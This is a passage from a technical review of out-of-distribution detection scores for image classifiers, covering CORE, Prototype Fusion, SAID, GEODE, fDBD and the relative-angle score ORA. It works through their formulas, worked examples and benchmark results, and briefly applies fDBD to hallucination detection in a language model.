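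Energy(z) + cos(z⊥, m_c),

after shifting and scaling both terms to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on ID training data.

CORE had the highest average AUROC of 17 scores tested on two CIFAR-100 networks and three ImageNet networks, at 84.9%, followed by Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one, at 83.6%. Energy alone averaged 80.6% and the cosine alone 81.3%, so combining them in CORE helped. The cosine scored higher than Energy on all three ImageNet networks and lower on both CIFAR-100 networks.

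The main results use only about 13 training images per class for ImageNet, which disadvantages some competing scores. With all the training images, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on ViT-B rose from 44.8% to 77.8%. CORE still had the highest average AUROC over the three ImageNet networks, at 87.9%, compared with 86.3% for the Mahalanobis score.

The measured correlations between the two terms were 0.30 and 0.40, low enough for each term to catch some of the other's errors but too high for the terms to be independent. Yang and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that the terms fail almost independently because z∥ and z⊥ are perpendicular. But perpendicular vectors can produce correlated scores, and Energy doesn't depend on z∥ alone. In the small network, (3, 1) splits into (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the dog logit of 2 comes entirely from (0, 1).

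Neural collapse also suggests another interpretation of CORE's cosine term. In a fully collapsed network, a training feature of class c is z = μ + λw_c, where μ is the ID mean. CORE does not subtract μ, so removing the part of z along w_c leaves only a part of μ. If μ is far from the origin, as in ResNet-50, the cosine may largely measure whether a feature contains the component that all training features share.

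### Cosines at several layers

The scores described so far use only the penultimate layer. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) computes the CTM score at each of the last three stages of a convolutional network and averages the results. At each stage, it first averages every channel over the image and scales the resulting vector to length one. Equal weights for the three stages worked best.

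The earlier stages help with some OOD images and hurt with others. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Prototype Fusion had an AUROC of 96.3% on house numbers, against 79.8% for MSP. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs resemble the training images but show other classes, it had 67.6%, against 75.7% for MSP. Early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, so they can help detect an unfamiliar kind of picture but can miss a new class.

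Prototype Fusion's lead over older scores on ImageNet is hard to trust. Gul and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 87.0% for it on ResNet-50, but only 50.3% for Energy, which is no better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues measured 86.2% for Energy on ResNet-50 with OOD images from the same four sources. The two groups may have used differently trained networks. Gul and colleagues also reported a higher AUROC on ResNet-50 for another recent method, LaREx (89.0%), although its FPR95 was slightly worse.

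Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use several layers, but first encode each layer's activations with a separate sparse autoencoder trained on ID images. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct its input from a list of numbers, only a few of which may differ from zero. Ideally, each entry in the list stands for one recognisable concept. For each layer, they take the cosine between a new image's list and the average list of the predicted class, then average these cosines over the layers.

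On a ViT-B/16, this method, SAID, has an average AUROC of 92.4% over eight OOD datasets, three points more than the next best score. Three of those datasets (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and COVID images) look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Over OpenOOD's five datasets, SAID's lead over relative Mahalanobis shrinks to 1.4 points (88.9% against 87.5%), and most of that comes from Textures. On SSB-hard and NINCO, the two scores perform almost equally well. On ResNet-50, SAID has the highest average over all eight datasets but is slightly behind MaxLogit on OpenOOD's five (84.0% against 84.3%).

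Engineers can also use the autoencoders to see which concepts an image activated. To name the concepts, Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model label each entry using the 25 training images that activated it most. The activated concepts matched the picture more often for ID images than for OOD images.

### Does the length of a feature matter?

The argument for discarding feature length is that a long feature raises MaxLogit and Energy whatever its direction. Nguyen and colleagues note that OOD features can be long, and that long weight vectors and large constants can also raise an OOD image's score. Demirel and colleagues argue that even length measured from the ID mean may not indicate whether an input is OOD. They support this with a histogram of CIFAR-10 and Textures images, but the histogram shows the sine of an angle that depends on length, rather than length itself, and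 covers only one pair of datasets.

Direct measurements on a similar network suggest otherwise. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured features in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Measured from the ID mean, near-OOD features were on average 16% shorter than ID features, and far-OOD features were 24% shorter. Measured from the origin, OOD features had an average length of 5.93 and ID features 6.25, a gap of only 5%. This suggests that length, like angle, can be more informative when measured from the ID mean, but a difference between averages doesn't show how well length separates individual images.

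Liu and Qin explain the gap by neural collapse. They argue that class means need space to sit at equal angles, which pushes ID features away from the origin, while nothing pushes OOD features outwards. The first step is weak because vectors at equal angles can have any length. A better explanation is that training with cross-entropy favours longer features for training images, although OOD features may lengthen too.

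Liu and Qin put length back into NCI because the angle depends on tight clusters, and ResNet-50's ImageNet features cluster less tightly than those of the CIFAR-10 network. Their comparison of norms suggests that ordinary length, the L2 norm, accounts for only part of the benefit. Adding the L2 norm to pScore raised the average AUROC from 84.4% to 85.8%, while adding the L1 norm raised it to 88.6%. Of two features with the same L2 norm, the one with more evenly spread entries has the larger L1 norm, so NCI may also give higher scores to features that activate many entries. However, Liu and Qin tried the same four values of α for both norms, which differ greatly in scale, so the L2 norm may have done worse partly because none of the four suited it.

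Results from other networks show that feature length is not always useful. In Zhang and Xiang's tests, whether length helped depended on the last layer and the loss. In Müller and Hein's tests, natural OOD photographs often had longer features than ImageNet photographs, so rewarding length would harm detection. An engineer should therefore check whether length helps on their own network before adding it to a score. Results on noise images may not predict how natural OOD photographs behave.

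Discarding length can also, in theory, make detection worse. Abrahao cites a result that under neural collapse, scores based on normalised logits do little better than guessing on near-OOD data. Practical networks can be far from neural collapse. With Liu and Qin's ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, pScore had an AUROC of 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and 89.7% on Tiny ImageNet, slightly better than MSP on both.

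GEODE, Abrahao's own method, trains the network so that length becomes informative. It makes synthetic outliers by shuffling each entry of the feature separately among the images in a batch, then penalises them for deviating from a target length

t = s² · α · r,

where s is the outlier's largest cosine with a class mean, r is the average length of ID features and α is usually 0.2. An outlier with a cosine of 0.9 gets a target of 16% of the ID length, and one with a cosine of 0.1 gets 0.2%. The aim is to shorten outliers without moving those near a class all the way to the origin, since nearest-neighbour scores rely on the arrangement of features there. On CIFAR-10, a further term lengthens ID features that are shorter than average.

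On CIFAR-10, GEODE raised the Energy score's near-OOD AUROC from 87.6% to 92.3% but lowered the nearest-neighbour score's from 90.6% to 89.0%. On CIFAR-100, it raised Energy's AUROC by only 0.2 points compared with a network trained for the same length of time. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered Energy's AUROC by 0.9 points.

The angle in the target may contribute little, and much of the gain may come from making outlier feature vectors short. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, shuffled features had an average largest cosine of only 0.096, so most targets would be close to zero whatever the formula. Replacing s² with s also gave nearly identical results.

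GEODE did not improve a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. Abrahao attributes this partly to layer normalisation, a step just before the classifier that rescales each feature and removes most of the variation in length. In such a network, a score that ignores length discards little information.

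## Distance to the decision boundary and the fDBD score

Cosine scores compare a feature with the direction of a class. A feature's position relative to the decision boundaries can also help detect OOD inputs. A prediction is fragile if a small change to the feature would switch it from "cat" to "dog". Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, expected OOD inputs to produce more fragile predictions than ID inputs. Their score, fDBD, averages a feature's distances to the decision boundaries and divides the average by the feature's distance to the ID mean. Demirel and colleagues describe it as the existing method closest to ORA.

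### Measuring the distance

Liu and Qin define the distance from a feature z to the decision boundary of class c as the length of the smallest change to z that makes the classifier predict c. Finding it exactly means searching the whole region in which c has the largest logit. Their shortcut considers only c and the predicted class ŷ, and measures the distance to the boundary between those two:

D(z, c) = |(w_ŷ − w_c)·z + b_ŷ − b_c| / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖.

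The numerator is the gap between the two logits, which the classifier computes anyway. The denominator depends only on the weights, so an engineer can compute it in advance.

This distance is a lower bound on the distance to the region where the classifier predicts c. The classifier predicts c only if the logit of c exceeds every other logit, but the formula gives the distance to the nearest point where the logit of c equals that of the originally predicted class. Ignoring the other logits can make the distance smaller but cannot make it larger.

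The feature (10, 8) in the network for cats, dogs and horses shows the difference. For "horse", the formula gives 11.70, the distance to the point (−1.1, 4.3), where the cat and horse logits are both −2.2. But the dog logit there is 8.6, so the classifier would predict "dog". The nearest point where the horse logit ties for largest is (0.25, 0.25), 12.45 away.

The formula is exact for the class c whose boundary is nearest to z. Let p be the projection of z onto that boundary. All the other boundaries are at least as far away, so the straight path from z to p doesn't cross any of them. At p, c therefore ties with the originally predicted class for the largest logit, and an arbitrarily small step further makes the classifier predict c.

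Liu and Qin also checked the formula against an iterative search for the smallest change. The two differed by less than 1.5%. Because the search can only overestimate the true distance and the formula can only underestimate it, the formula's error was also below 1.5%. The search took 992 ms per image for each class.

The fDBD paper justifies the shortcut partly by saying that a class's region is generally non-convex. That is wrong for a linear last layer, where each region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. A standard quadratic-programming solver could find the exact distance, but running one for every class and image would still be much slower than using the formula.

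### Do ID features lie further away?

Liu and Qin plotted the distances for a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They sorted each image's distances to the boundaries from smallest to largest and compared ID with OOD images at different ranks. On all three networks, ID features tended to lie further from the boundaries than OOD features.

Demirel and colleagues repeated the check on a much simpler network, a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST digits, with Fashion-MNIST clothing images as OOD data. The average distance was 5.86 for digits and 4.77 for clothing, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.82. The ranges overlapped widely, at 2.69 to 7.49 for digits and 1.99 to 6.66 for clothing. If both sets of distances were normally distributed, raw distance would have an AUROC of about 86% and an FPR95 of about 47%. The premise therefore held on average,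 but the check covered only one small network and clothing images that look nothing like digits.

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) found the same tendency with another measure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*. For each class other than the predicted one, they use training features to construct a nearby feature that the classifier assigns to that class. They average the distances to these features and, like Liu and Qin, divide by the distance to the ID mean. On CIFAR-10 networks, the result averaged 0.14 for ID images and 0.07 for images of house numbers. Because the constructed features come from training data, this score may reflect where the training features lie as well as where the boundaries are.

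The tendency is weaker when the OOD images resemble the training images more closely. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, whose OOD images come from ImageNet's validation set, fDBD had an AUROC between 66.6% and 80.4% and an FPR95 of at least 71.6% on eight networks. fDBD also does worse when the ID images are mildly corrupted. When Liu and Qin added noise, blur and similar corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, its average AUROC fell from 94.2% to 91.9% at the mildest level and 90.9% at the next.

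Training affects the distances too. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) argues that fDBD depends heavily on how well the classes separate in feature space. Liu and Qin's results are consistent with this. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, fDBD's FPR95 was 31.1% after ordinary training and 11.9% after supervised contrastive training, which pulls features of the same class together.

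There are two explanations for why OOD features lie closer to the boundaries. Demirel and colleagues attribute it to OOD features aligning less closely with the class weight vectors than ID features do. Ding and colleagues found a different cause when they trained a CIFAR-10 network with two-dimensional features and plotted them. The features of OOD images of house numbers gathered near the origin instead of spreading out along the boundaries. Boundaries often meet near the origin, so a feature there is close to all of them whatever its direction.

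### Why raw distance misleads

Suppose the ID mean is at the origin and the boundary between two classes is the vertical line x = 0. The features (3, 1) and (3, 3) have the same raw distance to the boundary, 3, but their distances to the ID mean are 3.16 and 4.24. Dividing the first distance by the second gives 0.95 for (3, 1) and 0.71 for (3, 3). The ratio is lower for (3, 3) because it is as far from the mean along the boundary as it is away from the boundary, whereas (3, 1) is displaced mostly away from the boundary.

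If the boundaries pass through the ID mean, doubling a feature's distance from the mean without changing its direction doubles its distance to every boundary. A feature far from the mean can then look safely in-distribution even when its direction is ambiguous. Liu and Qin observed this on CIFAR-10 when they grouped images by their distance from the mean. Boundary distances increased with distance from the mean for both ID and OOD images, so OOD features far from the mean had about the same boundary distances as ID features close to it. Within a group, ID and OOD images were much easier to separate.

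The fDBD score therefore divides by the distance to the mean. With C classes, it is

fDBD(z) = [1/(C − 1)] · Σ D(z, c) / ‖z − μ‖,

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. For two features in the cat, dog and horse network, with an ID mean of (0.5, 0), the calculation is as follows.

| Feature | Distance to cat–dog boundary | Distance to cat–horse boundary | Average | Distance to ID mean | fDBD |
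|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.41 | 2.85 | 2.13 | 2.69 | 0.79 |
| (10, 8) | 1.41 | 11.70 | 6.56 | 12.42 | 0.53 |

The average distance ranks the poorly aligned feature, (10, 8), higher, as MaxLogit and Energy do. Dividing by the distance to the mean reverses the ranking.

The division also brings fDBD close to a cosine score. Suppose that the class weight vectors have equal lengths and equal angles, as in neural collapse, and that all boundaries pass through the ID mean. The weight vectors then add up to zero, so the sum of (w_ŷ − w_c)·(z − μ) over the other classes is C times w_ŷ·(z − μ). All the denominators ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖ are equal, and the score simplifies to

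fDBD(z) = √(C / (2(C − 1))) · cos(w_ŷ, z − μ).

In this limit, fDBD ranks inputs in the same order as the cosine in NCI. Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the two scores can differ. Demirel and colleagues instead rewrite fDBD as a ratio of two sines, which leads to ORA.

### Testing the division

Liu and Qin tested the numerator and denominator separately on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent, where a higher value of each quantity counts as more in-distribution.

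| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to boundaries | 90.51 | 85.55 | 83.05 | 86.79 |
| Distance to ID mean | 47.84 | 58.59 | 58.95 | 41.92 |
| fDBD | 93.67 | 86.97 | 84.27 | 92.12 |

The distance to the mean is a poor score by itself, but dividing the distance to the decision boundary by it improves the result on all four datasets. The gain ranges from 1.2 points on Places to 5.3 on Textures.

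Part of the gain on Textures probably comes from dividing by the distance to the mean, which tends to lower the scores of textures. An AUROC of 41.92% means that a texture is further from the mean than an ID image in about 58% of pairs. On SUN and Places, ID images are usually further away, so the division tends to work against the detector. The detector still gains more than a point on each, which is better evidence that features should be compared at equal distances from the mean.

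Dividing can also discard useful information. If OOD features lie close to the boundaries only because they are short, as Ding and colleagues' plot suggests, and the ID mean is near the origin, dividing removes much of the difference in boundary distance between ID and OOD features.

### How many boundaries to use

Liu and Qin also tried averaging only the k smallest distances, still dividing by the distance to the mean. Detection improved as k grew, up to all 9 other classes on CIFAR-10 and all 999 on ImageNet. This is probably because the distance to the nearest boundary, like MSP, is not very informative when two known classes look alike, whereas the boundaries with unrelated classes are still far away. Using every boundary also removes the need to tune k.

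*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that the least likely classes can add noise. It proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. These gaps are the numerators in the boundary-distance formula. With CLIP as the classifier, the lowest-ranked logits of ID and OOD images overlapped heavily, so LogitGap uses only the N highest logits. The method sets N using up to 100 ID images and synthetic outliers made from them.

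Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, applied fDBD to language models, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a class. To detect wrong answers, they averaged the score over each answer's tokens. On commonsense questions, the features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, lay closer to the boundaries when its answer was wrong. The AUROC was 68.15% using all the boundaries, 68.64% using only the boundary with the most likely alternative token, and 69.24% using those with the 1,000 most likely. The differences are small, but in the opposite direction to the ImageNet result. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, most alternatives are irrelevant at any point in a sentence, and averaging over them may dilute the useful distances.

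### The theoretical argument

Liu and Qin support fDBD with two propositions about an idealised classifier. They assume that:

- the classes are equally common, and each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in every direction;
- the class means have equal lengths and equal angles, with the ID mean at the origin;
- the classifier picks the class whose mean has the largest dot product with the feature;
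- features within 2σ of a class mean are ID and all others are OOD, and each of these ID regions lies entirely inside the decision region of its class.

By Proposition 5.1, the average distance to the nearest boundary, taken over all features at distance r from the ID mean, increases with r. This follows because every boundary passes through the origin, so scaling a feature by some factor scales its distance to each boundary by the same factor.

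By Proposition 5.2, ID features lie further on average from the nearest boundary than OOD features at the same distance r from the ID mean, for r between σ and 5σ. To prove this, Liu and Qin start at a point in the direction of a class mean and move towards a boundary while keeping r fixed. The distance to the boundary shrinks along the whole path, and the path leaves the ID region before it reaches the boundary.

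Both propositions concern the nearest boundary, while fDBD averages over all boundaries. The cosine formula extends the result to this average, since the cosine also falls steadily along the path. The definition of ID features as those within 2σ of their class mean is a more serious problem. Features in a ResNet-18 have 512 entries, and a Gaussian feature with that many entries typically lies about √512, or 22.6, standard deviations from its class mean. Nearly all ID features would therefore count as OOD. The proposition describes the geometry of decision regions but doesn't explain why real ID images lie further from the boundaries.

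A third result, Proposition B.1, concerns comparing boundary distances among features equally far from the mean. If ID and OOD features have the same distribution of distances to the mean, this comparison separates them at least as well as comparing boundary distances overall. Separation is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. The condition holds only roughly on ImageNet. If the distributions were identical, using the distance to the mean as a score would give an FPR95 of 95%, but Liu and Qin measured 99.6% on Textures.

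### Speed and storage

Computing fDBD adds almost no time to classification. Liu and Qin measured 0.53 ms per image for both MSP and fDBD, 0.70 ms for ViM and 1.95 ms for nearest neighbours, using a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 on a Tesla T4 graphics processor. Stoica and colleagues report 8.74 ms for their counterfactual score with 100 classes.

On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Liu and Qin report times of 6.81 ms for fDBD and 7.04 ms for MSP. They took the MSP figure from earlier work by Yiyou Sun and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show that fDBD is faster. For 1,000 classes, fDBD needs the length of the difference between each pair of weight vectors. These 499,500 lengths take up about 2 MB. It also needs the ID mean, which has 2,048 entries. Computing the mean takes one pass through the training images but doesn't require their labels.

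## The relative-angle score, step by step

ORA uses the same three points as fDBD: a feature, its projection onto a decision boundary and the ID mean. These points form a triangle. fDBD divides the length of one side by the length of another, while ORA measures the angle at the ID mean. Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024) called the same score LAFO in *Look Around and Find Out*, an earlier version of the ORA paper. They expected larger angles for ID inputs than for OOD inputs.

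### The algorithm

For each new image, the calculation has five steps.

1. Run the network to get the feature z and the predicted class ŷ.
2. For every other class c, project z onto the boundary between ŷ and c:

   p_c = z − [((w_ŷ − w_c)·z + b_ŷ − b_c) / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖²] (w_ŷ − w_c).

3. Subtract the ID mean μ from both points, which gives z − μ and p_c − μ.
4. Compute the angle between the two results:

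   θ_c = arccos[ (z − μ)·(p_c − μ) / (‖z − μ‖ ‖p_c − μ‖) ].

5. Keep the largest angle: ORA(z) = max θ_c.

The network for cats, dogs and horses has an ID mean of (0.5, 0) and classifies the feature (3, 1) as cat. The cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 4, and the difference between their weight vectors is (2, −2), with a squared length of 8. The projection is (3, 1) − 4/8 × (2, −2) = (2, 2). Subtracting the mean from the feature and the projection gives (2.5, 1) and (1.5, 2), which point 21.8° and 53.1° above the horizontal, so the angle for dog is 31.3°. For horse, the logit gap is 9, the weight difference is (3, 1) and the projection is (0.3, 0.1), which gives an angle of 131.6°.

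| Feature | Angle for dog | Angle for horse | ORA | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 31.3° | 131.6° | 131.6° | 0.79 |
| (10, 8) | 6.5° | 70.3° | 70.3° | 0.53 |

ORA and fDBD both rank the better-aligned feature, (3, 1), first. In both rows, the ORA score comes from the angle for horse, the least likely class, so the angle for dog, the only serious alternative to cat, has no effect on it.

### Cost and storage

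The computation ORA requires grows linearly with the number of classes, as Demirel and colleagues point out. Following the steps literally on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes means computing 999 projections with 2,048 entries each. That is a few times the computation in the last layer, but very little compared with the roughly four billion multiplications in the whole network.

An engineer can also skip the projections. Let D be the feature's distance to a boundary and r its distance to the ID mean. Let m be the mean's own distance to that boundary, counted as positive if the mean lies on the predicted class's side and negative otherwise. Then

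cos θ = [r² − D(D − m)] / [r √(r² − D² + 2Dm)].

D is the gap between two logits at the feature, and m is the gap between the same two logits at the mean, each divided by ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖. Each class then takes only a few operations. The total number of operations is proportional to the number of classes plus the number of feature entries, the same scaling Liu and Qin give for fDBD.

The score stores only one training statistic, the ID mean, which takes 8 KB for ResNet-50, compared with 25 MB for a Mahalanobis score. The shortcut also needs the 1,000 logits at the mean and the 2 MB of weight-difference lengths that fDBD uses.

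### How the position of the mean affects the angle

Suppose a network has only two classes, with weight vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and both constants equal to zero. The boundary is then the vertical line x = 0, and the feature (3, 1) projects to (0, 1). For three positions of the ID mean, the table shows the angle θ, the angle α at the projected point, and the fDBD ratio.

| ID mean | θ | α | fDBD ratio |
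|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 108.4° | 45° | 1.34 |
| (0, 0) | 71.6° | 90° | 0.95 |
| (−1, 0) | 31.0° | 135° | 0.73 |

A line drawn from the mean parallel to the boundary splits θ into two parts:

θ = arctan((D − m)/a) + arctan(m/a),

where a is the distance from the mean to the feature, measured parallel to the boundary. With the mean at (1, 0), D is 3 and both m and a are 1, so the parts are 63.4° and 45°. The formula holds in any number of dimensions.

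The angle increases more and more slowly as the feature gets farther from the boundary, although Demirel and colleagues describe it as proportional to that distance. With the mean at (0, 0), θ is 71.6° for the feature (3, 1), 80.5° for (6, 1) and 88.1° for (30, 1).

The position of the mean matters most when a is small. For the feature (3, 0), a is zero if the mean is at (1, 0) or (−1, 0). θ is 180°, its highest possible value, in the first case and 0°, its lowest, in the second. The fDBD ratio changes far less, from 1.5 to 0.75. The network for cats, dogs and horses is similarly sensitive. Its ID mean is only 0.16 from the cat–horse boundary, but moving the mean onto that boundary would reduce the angle for (3, 1) from 131.6° to 86.8°, because a is also only 0.16. A feature with hundreds of entries will rarely lie so exactly opposite the mean, so angles in real networks should be more stable.

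The logits at the mean determine which side of each boundary the mean lies on. If the predicted class has a low logit there, the mean lies on the other class's side of most of the predicted class's boundaries, which tends to lower the angles. Typical scores can therefore differ between classes, although all classes share the same threshold. Taking the largest angle reduces this problem, since one boundary with the mean on the predicted class's side may be enough for a high score.

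### From a ratio of sides to an angle

The law of sines connects fDBD and ORA. In any triangle, the length of a side divided by the sine of the opposite angle is the same for all three sides. The side opposite θ runs from the feature to its projection and has length D. The side opposite α runs from the feature to the mean and has length r. Therefore

D / sin θ = r / sin α, and so D / r = sin θ / sin α.

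The ratio D/r is the fDBD term for this boundary. With the mean at (1, 0), it is 0.949/0.707 = 1.34, as in the table. An appendix to the ORA paper instead places θ at the feature and α at the mean. That contradicts both the formula and the definition of ORA, so those labels must be wrong.

Demirel and colleagues keep only θ because they think α reflects the feature's length, and that dividing by sin(α) therefore only adds noise.

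This description of α is only partly right. The angle at the projection depends on where the projection lies relative to the mean, and not on how far the feature is from the boundary:

cos α = m / √(m² + a²).

Moving the feature from (3, 1) to (6, 1) makes it longer but leaves α unchanged. Moving it parallel to the boundary, away from the mean, brings α closer to 90°. If a is much larger than m for nearly all inputs, sin α is nearly always close to 1, and removing it from fDBD makes little difference.

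ORA also differs from fDBD in taking the largest value over the classes instead of the average, and in using θ instead of sin θ. The second difference matters for angles above 90°, because θ and 180° − θ have the same sine. For example, moving the mean from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the angle from 71.6° to 108.4°, but sin θ is 0.949 in both cases.

### When the mean lies on the boundary

If the ID mean lies on the boundary, so does the line from the projection to the mean. The line from the projection to the feature is perpendicular to the boundary, so α is 90° and sin θ = D/r. The angle θ is then between 0° and 90°, where sine increases with the angle, so θ and the fDBD ratio rank all inputs in the same order for that boundary. The complete scores can still rank inputs differently because one is a maximum and the other an average.

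In this case ORA is also a cosine score. The two classes have equal logits at the mean, so the logit gap at the feature is (w_ŷ − w_c)·(z − μ). Dividing by the two lengths gives

sin θ_c = cos(w_ŷ − w_c, z − μ).

For the feature (3, 1) with the mean at (0, 0), the weight difference is (2, 0) and the cosine is 3/√10 = 0.949, which is the sine of 71.6°. The cosine in NCI, by Liu and Qin, is also taken with z − μ, but it uses only the predicted class's weight vector instead of a weight difference. CTM, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses class means and measures angles at the origin.

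Neural collapse, as Papyan and colleagues describe it, would put the ID mean on every boundary. In the limit, the classifier picks the nearest class mean, so the boundary between two classes is the set of points equally far from both means, including the ID mean. Real networks only approach this limit. An engineer can check how close a network comes by passing μ through the last layer. If all the logits are equal, the mean lies on every boundary. In the network for cats, dogs and horses, the logits at the mean are 1, 0 and 0.5, so it lies on none of them.

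Another natural reference point is the shifted origin in *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022). It is −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, all the logits are zero at this point, so it lies on every decision boundary. A relative angle measured from it would give a cosine score exactly, even without neural collapse. But unlike the ID mean, which summarises the training images, this point depends only on the last layer.

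### Why the least likely class sets the score

Under neural collapse, the differences between weight vectors all have the same length L. The class with the lowest logit then has the largest angle, and

sin ORA(z) = (highest logit − lowest logit) / (L ‖z − μ‖).

MSP depends mainly on how close the runner-up comes to the predicted class, whereas ORA depends on the lowest-ranked class and so can give a high score to an ambiguous feature. The table below gives the ORA scores of three features in a fully collapsed network. The first feature points along the weight vector of the predicted class, as training features do. The second points midway between that weight vector and another class's, so the classifier scores the two classes equally. The third points along the difference w_ŷ − w_c for some class c.

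| Classes | Along w_ŷ | Midway between two classes | Along w_ŷ − w_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0° | 60.0° | 90° |
| 10 | 48.2° | 34.0° | 90° |
| 1,000 | 45.0° | 30.0° | 90° |

With three classes, ORA cannot distinguish a feature perfectly aligned with cat from one halfway between cat and dog, because both make the same angle with the boundary between cat and horse. fDBD separates them, scoring the aligned feature 0.87 and the halfway feature 0.43. With ten or more classes, ORA can also tell them apart, because the halfway feature has a clearly smaller angle.

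As the last column shows, the highest score belongs to a feature that points away from one class as much as it points towards the predicted one. This remains true as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, this feature lies 45° from the predicted class's weight vector, yet its score is twice that of a typical training feature. A high ORA score therefore doesn't mean that a feature is typical of its class. Demirel and colleagues got better results with the maximum than with the average on both of their benchmarks, although this seems like a reason to prefer the average.

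### Shifting and rescaling the features

Suppose we add the same vector to every feature and adjust the constants in b to keep the logits the same. The feature, its projection and the ID mean all move by that vector, so the differences between them don't change, and neither does the angle. An angle measured at the origin would change. In the two-class example with the mean at (0, 0), shifting everything by (1, 0) would reduce the angle at the origin from 71.6° to 31.0°, even though the classifier's decisions would stay the same. Demirel and colleagues measure the angle at the ID mean to avoid this ambiguity.

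They also prove that the angle does not depend on the overall scale of the features. Take two networks with the same last layer and no constants, and suppose that every feature in the second is k times the corresponding feature in the first, for some positive k. Write v for w_ŷ − w_c. The second network's projection is

kz − [(v·kz)/‖v‖²] v = k(z − [(v·z)/‖v‖²] v) = kp.

The ID mean is also k times as large, since it is an average of features. In the formula for cos θ, the dot product and the product of the two lengths both grow by a factor of k², so the factors cancel and the angle stays the same. But the distance to the boundary grows by a factor of k.

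The proof leaves out the constants in b, which most classifiers have. The invariance still holds if the constants are also multiplied by k, because every boundary then moves outwards along with the features, but it fails if the constants stay fixed. For example, if the constants put the boundary at x = 1 and the ID mean is (0, 0), the feature (3, 1) projects to (1, 1) and θ is 26.6°. If all the features double while the boundary stays at x = 1, the feature becomes (6, 2), its projection becomes (1, 2) and θ rises to 45°. If the constants double too, the boundary moves to x = 2, the projection becomes (2, 2) and θ returns to 26.6°.

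Scale invariance makes it easier to combine several networks. Demirel and colleagues add up the networks' ORA scores, since longer features alone don't produce larger angles. fDBD is also scale-invariant because it divides one length by another. However, a network whose angles vary by 30° between images will still affect the sum of ORA scores more than one whose angles vary by 5°.

The invariance covers only changes that affect all directions equally. Doubling the second entry of every feature and halving the weights on that entry leaves the logits unchanged. But in the two-class example with the mean at (0, 0), the feature (3, 1) becomes (3, 2), and its angle falls from 71.6° to 56.3°. A Mahalanobis distance would not change, because the covariance matrix accounts for the new scale. ORA therefore depends partly on how large the network makes each entry.

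### Changes that the logits do not register

We add a third entry to the features in the two-class example. Both weight vectors are zero in that entry, and the ID mean is at the origin.

| Feature | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | ORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 4, −2 | 99.75% | 4 | 71.6° |
| (3, 3, 0) | 6, 0 | 99.75% | 6 | 45.0° |
| (3, 1, 5) | 4, −2 | 99.75% | 4 | 30.5° |
| (6, 2, 0) | 8, −4 | 99.9994% | 8 | 71.6° |

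Setting the third entry to 5 does not change the logits, so confidence-based scores computed from them stay the same. The distance to the boundary also stays at 3, but the distance to the ID mean rises from 3.16 to 5.92, and the angle falls from 71.6° to 30.5°. The second row differs from the first in the second entry. This difference raises both logits equally and so increases MaxLogit, but it reduces ORA.

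Directions that the last layer ignores can carry useful information about real images. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered images heavily but changed their features only along those directions. The images no longer resembled any ID image, but the classifier was still confident about them. The researchers who ran the experiment also proposed a score, NuSA, which is the cosine of the angle between a feature and the subspace spanned by the class weight vectors. On BiT, an ImageNet network, NuSA had an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures, higher than the logit-based scores Wang and colleagues tested.

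ORA contains a version of NuSA. If the mean lies on the boundary and P denotes the projection onto the subspace of the weight vectors, then

sin θ_c = [‖P(z − μ)‖ / ‖z − μ‖] · cos(w_ŷ − w_c, P(z − μ)).

The first factor is NuSA measured from the ID mean. It falls when more of the feature lies outside the subspace. The second factor measures how directly the part inside the subspace points away from the boundary with class c. For (3, 1, 5), the factors are 0.535 and 0.949, and their product is 0.507, the sine of 30.5°. NuSA alone does not account for individual classes, and Wang and colleagues attribute its weaker results on iNaturalist to this. ViM combines the two kinds of information by subtracting a penalty from the Energy score, while ORA in effect multiplies them.

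ORA treats all directions outside the subspace alike. A deviation of 5 lowers the angle by the same amount in a direction where the training features vary widely as in one where they hardly vary. Scores that use the covariance of the training features can distinguish these cases, as can the residual in ViM. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the residual outperformed NuSA on both Textures and iNaturalist. Demirel and colleagues say that relying on the mean alone may limit ORA.

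### Movement along a ray from the mean

In the last row of the table, the feature (6, 2, 0) lies in the same direction from the mean as (3, 1, 0) but twice as far away. Both have an angle of 71.6°, so ORA does not distinguish them. The feature (0.03, 0.01, 0), which almost coincides with the mean, also has this angle. When the mean lies on the boundary, θ depends only on the direction of z − μ.

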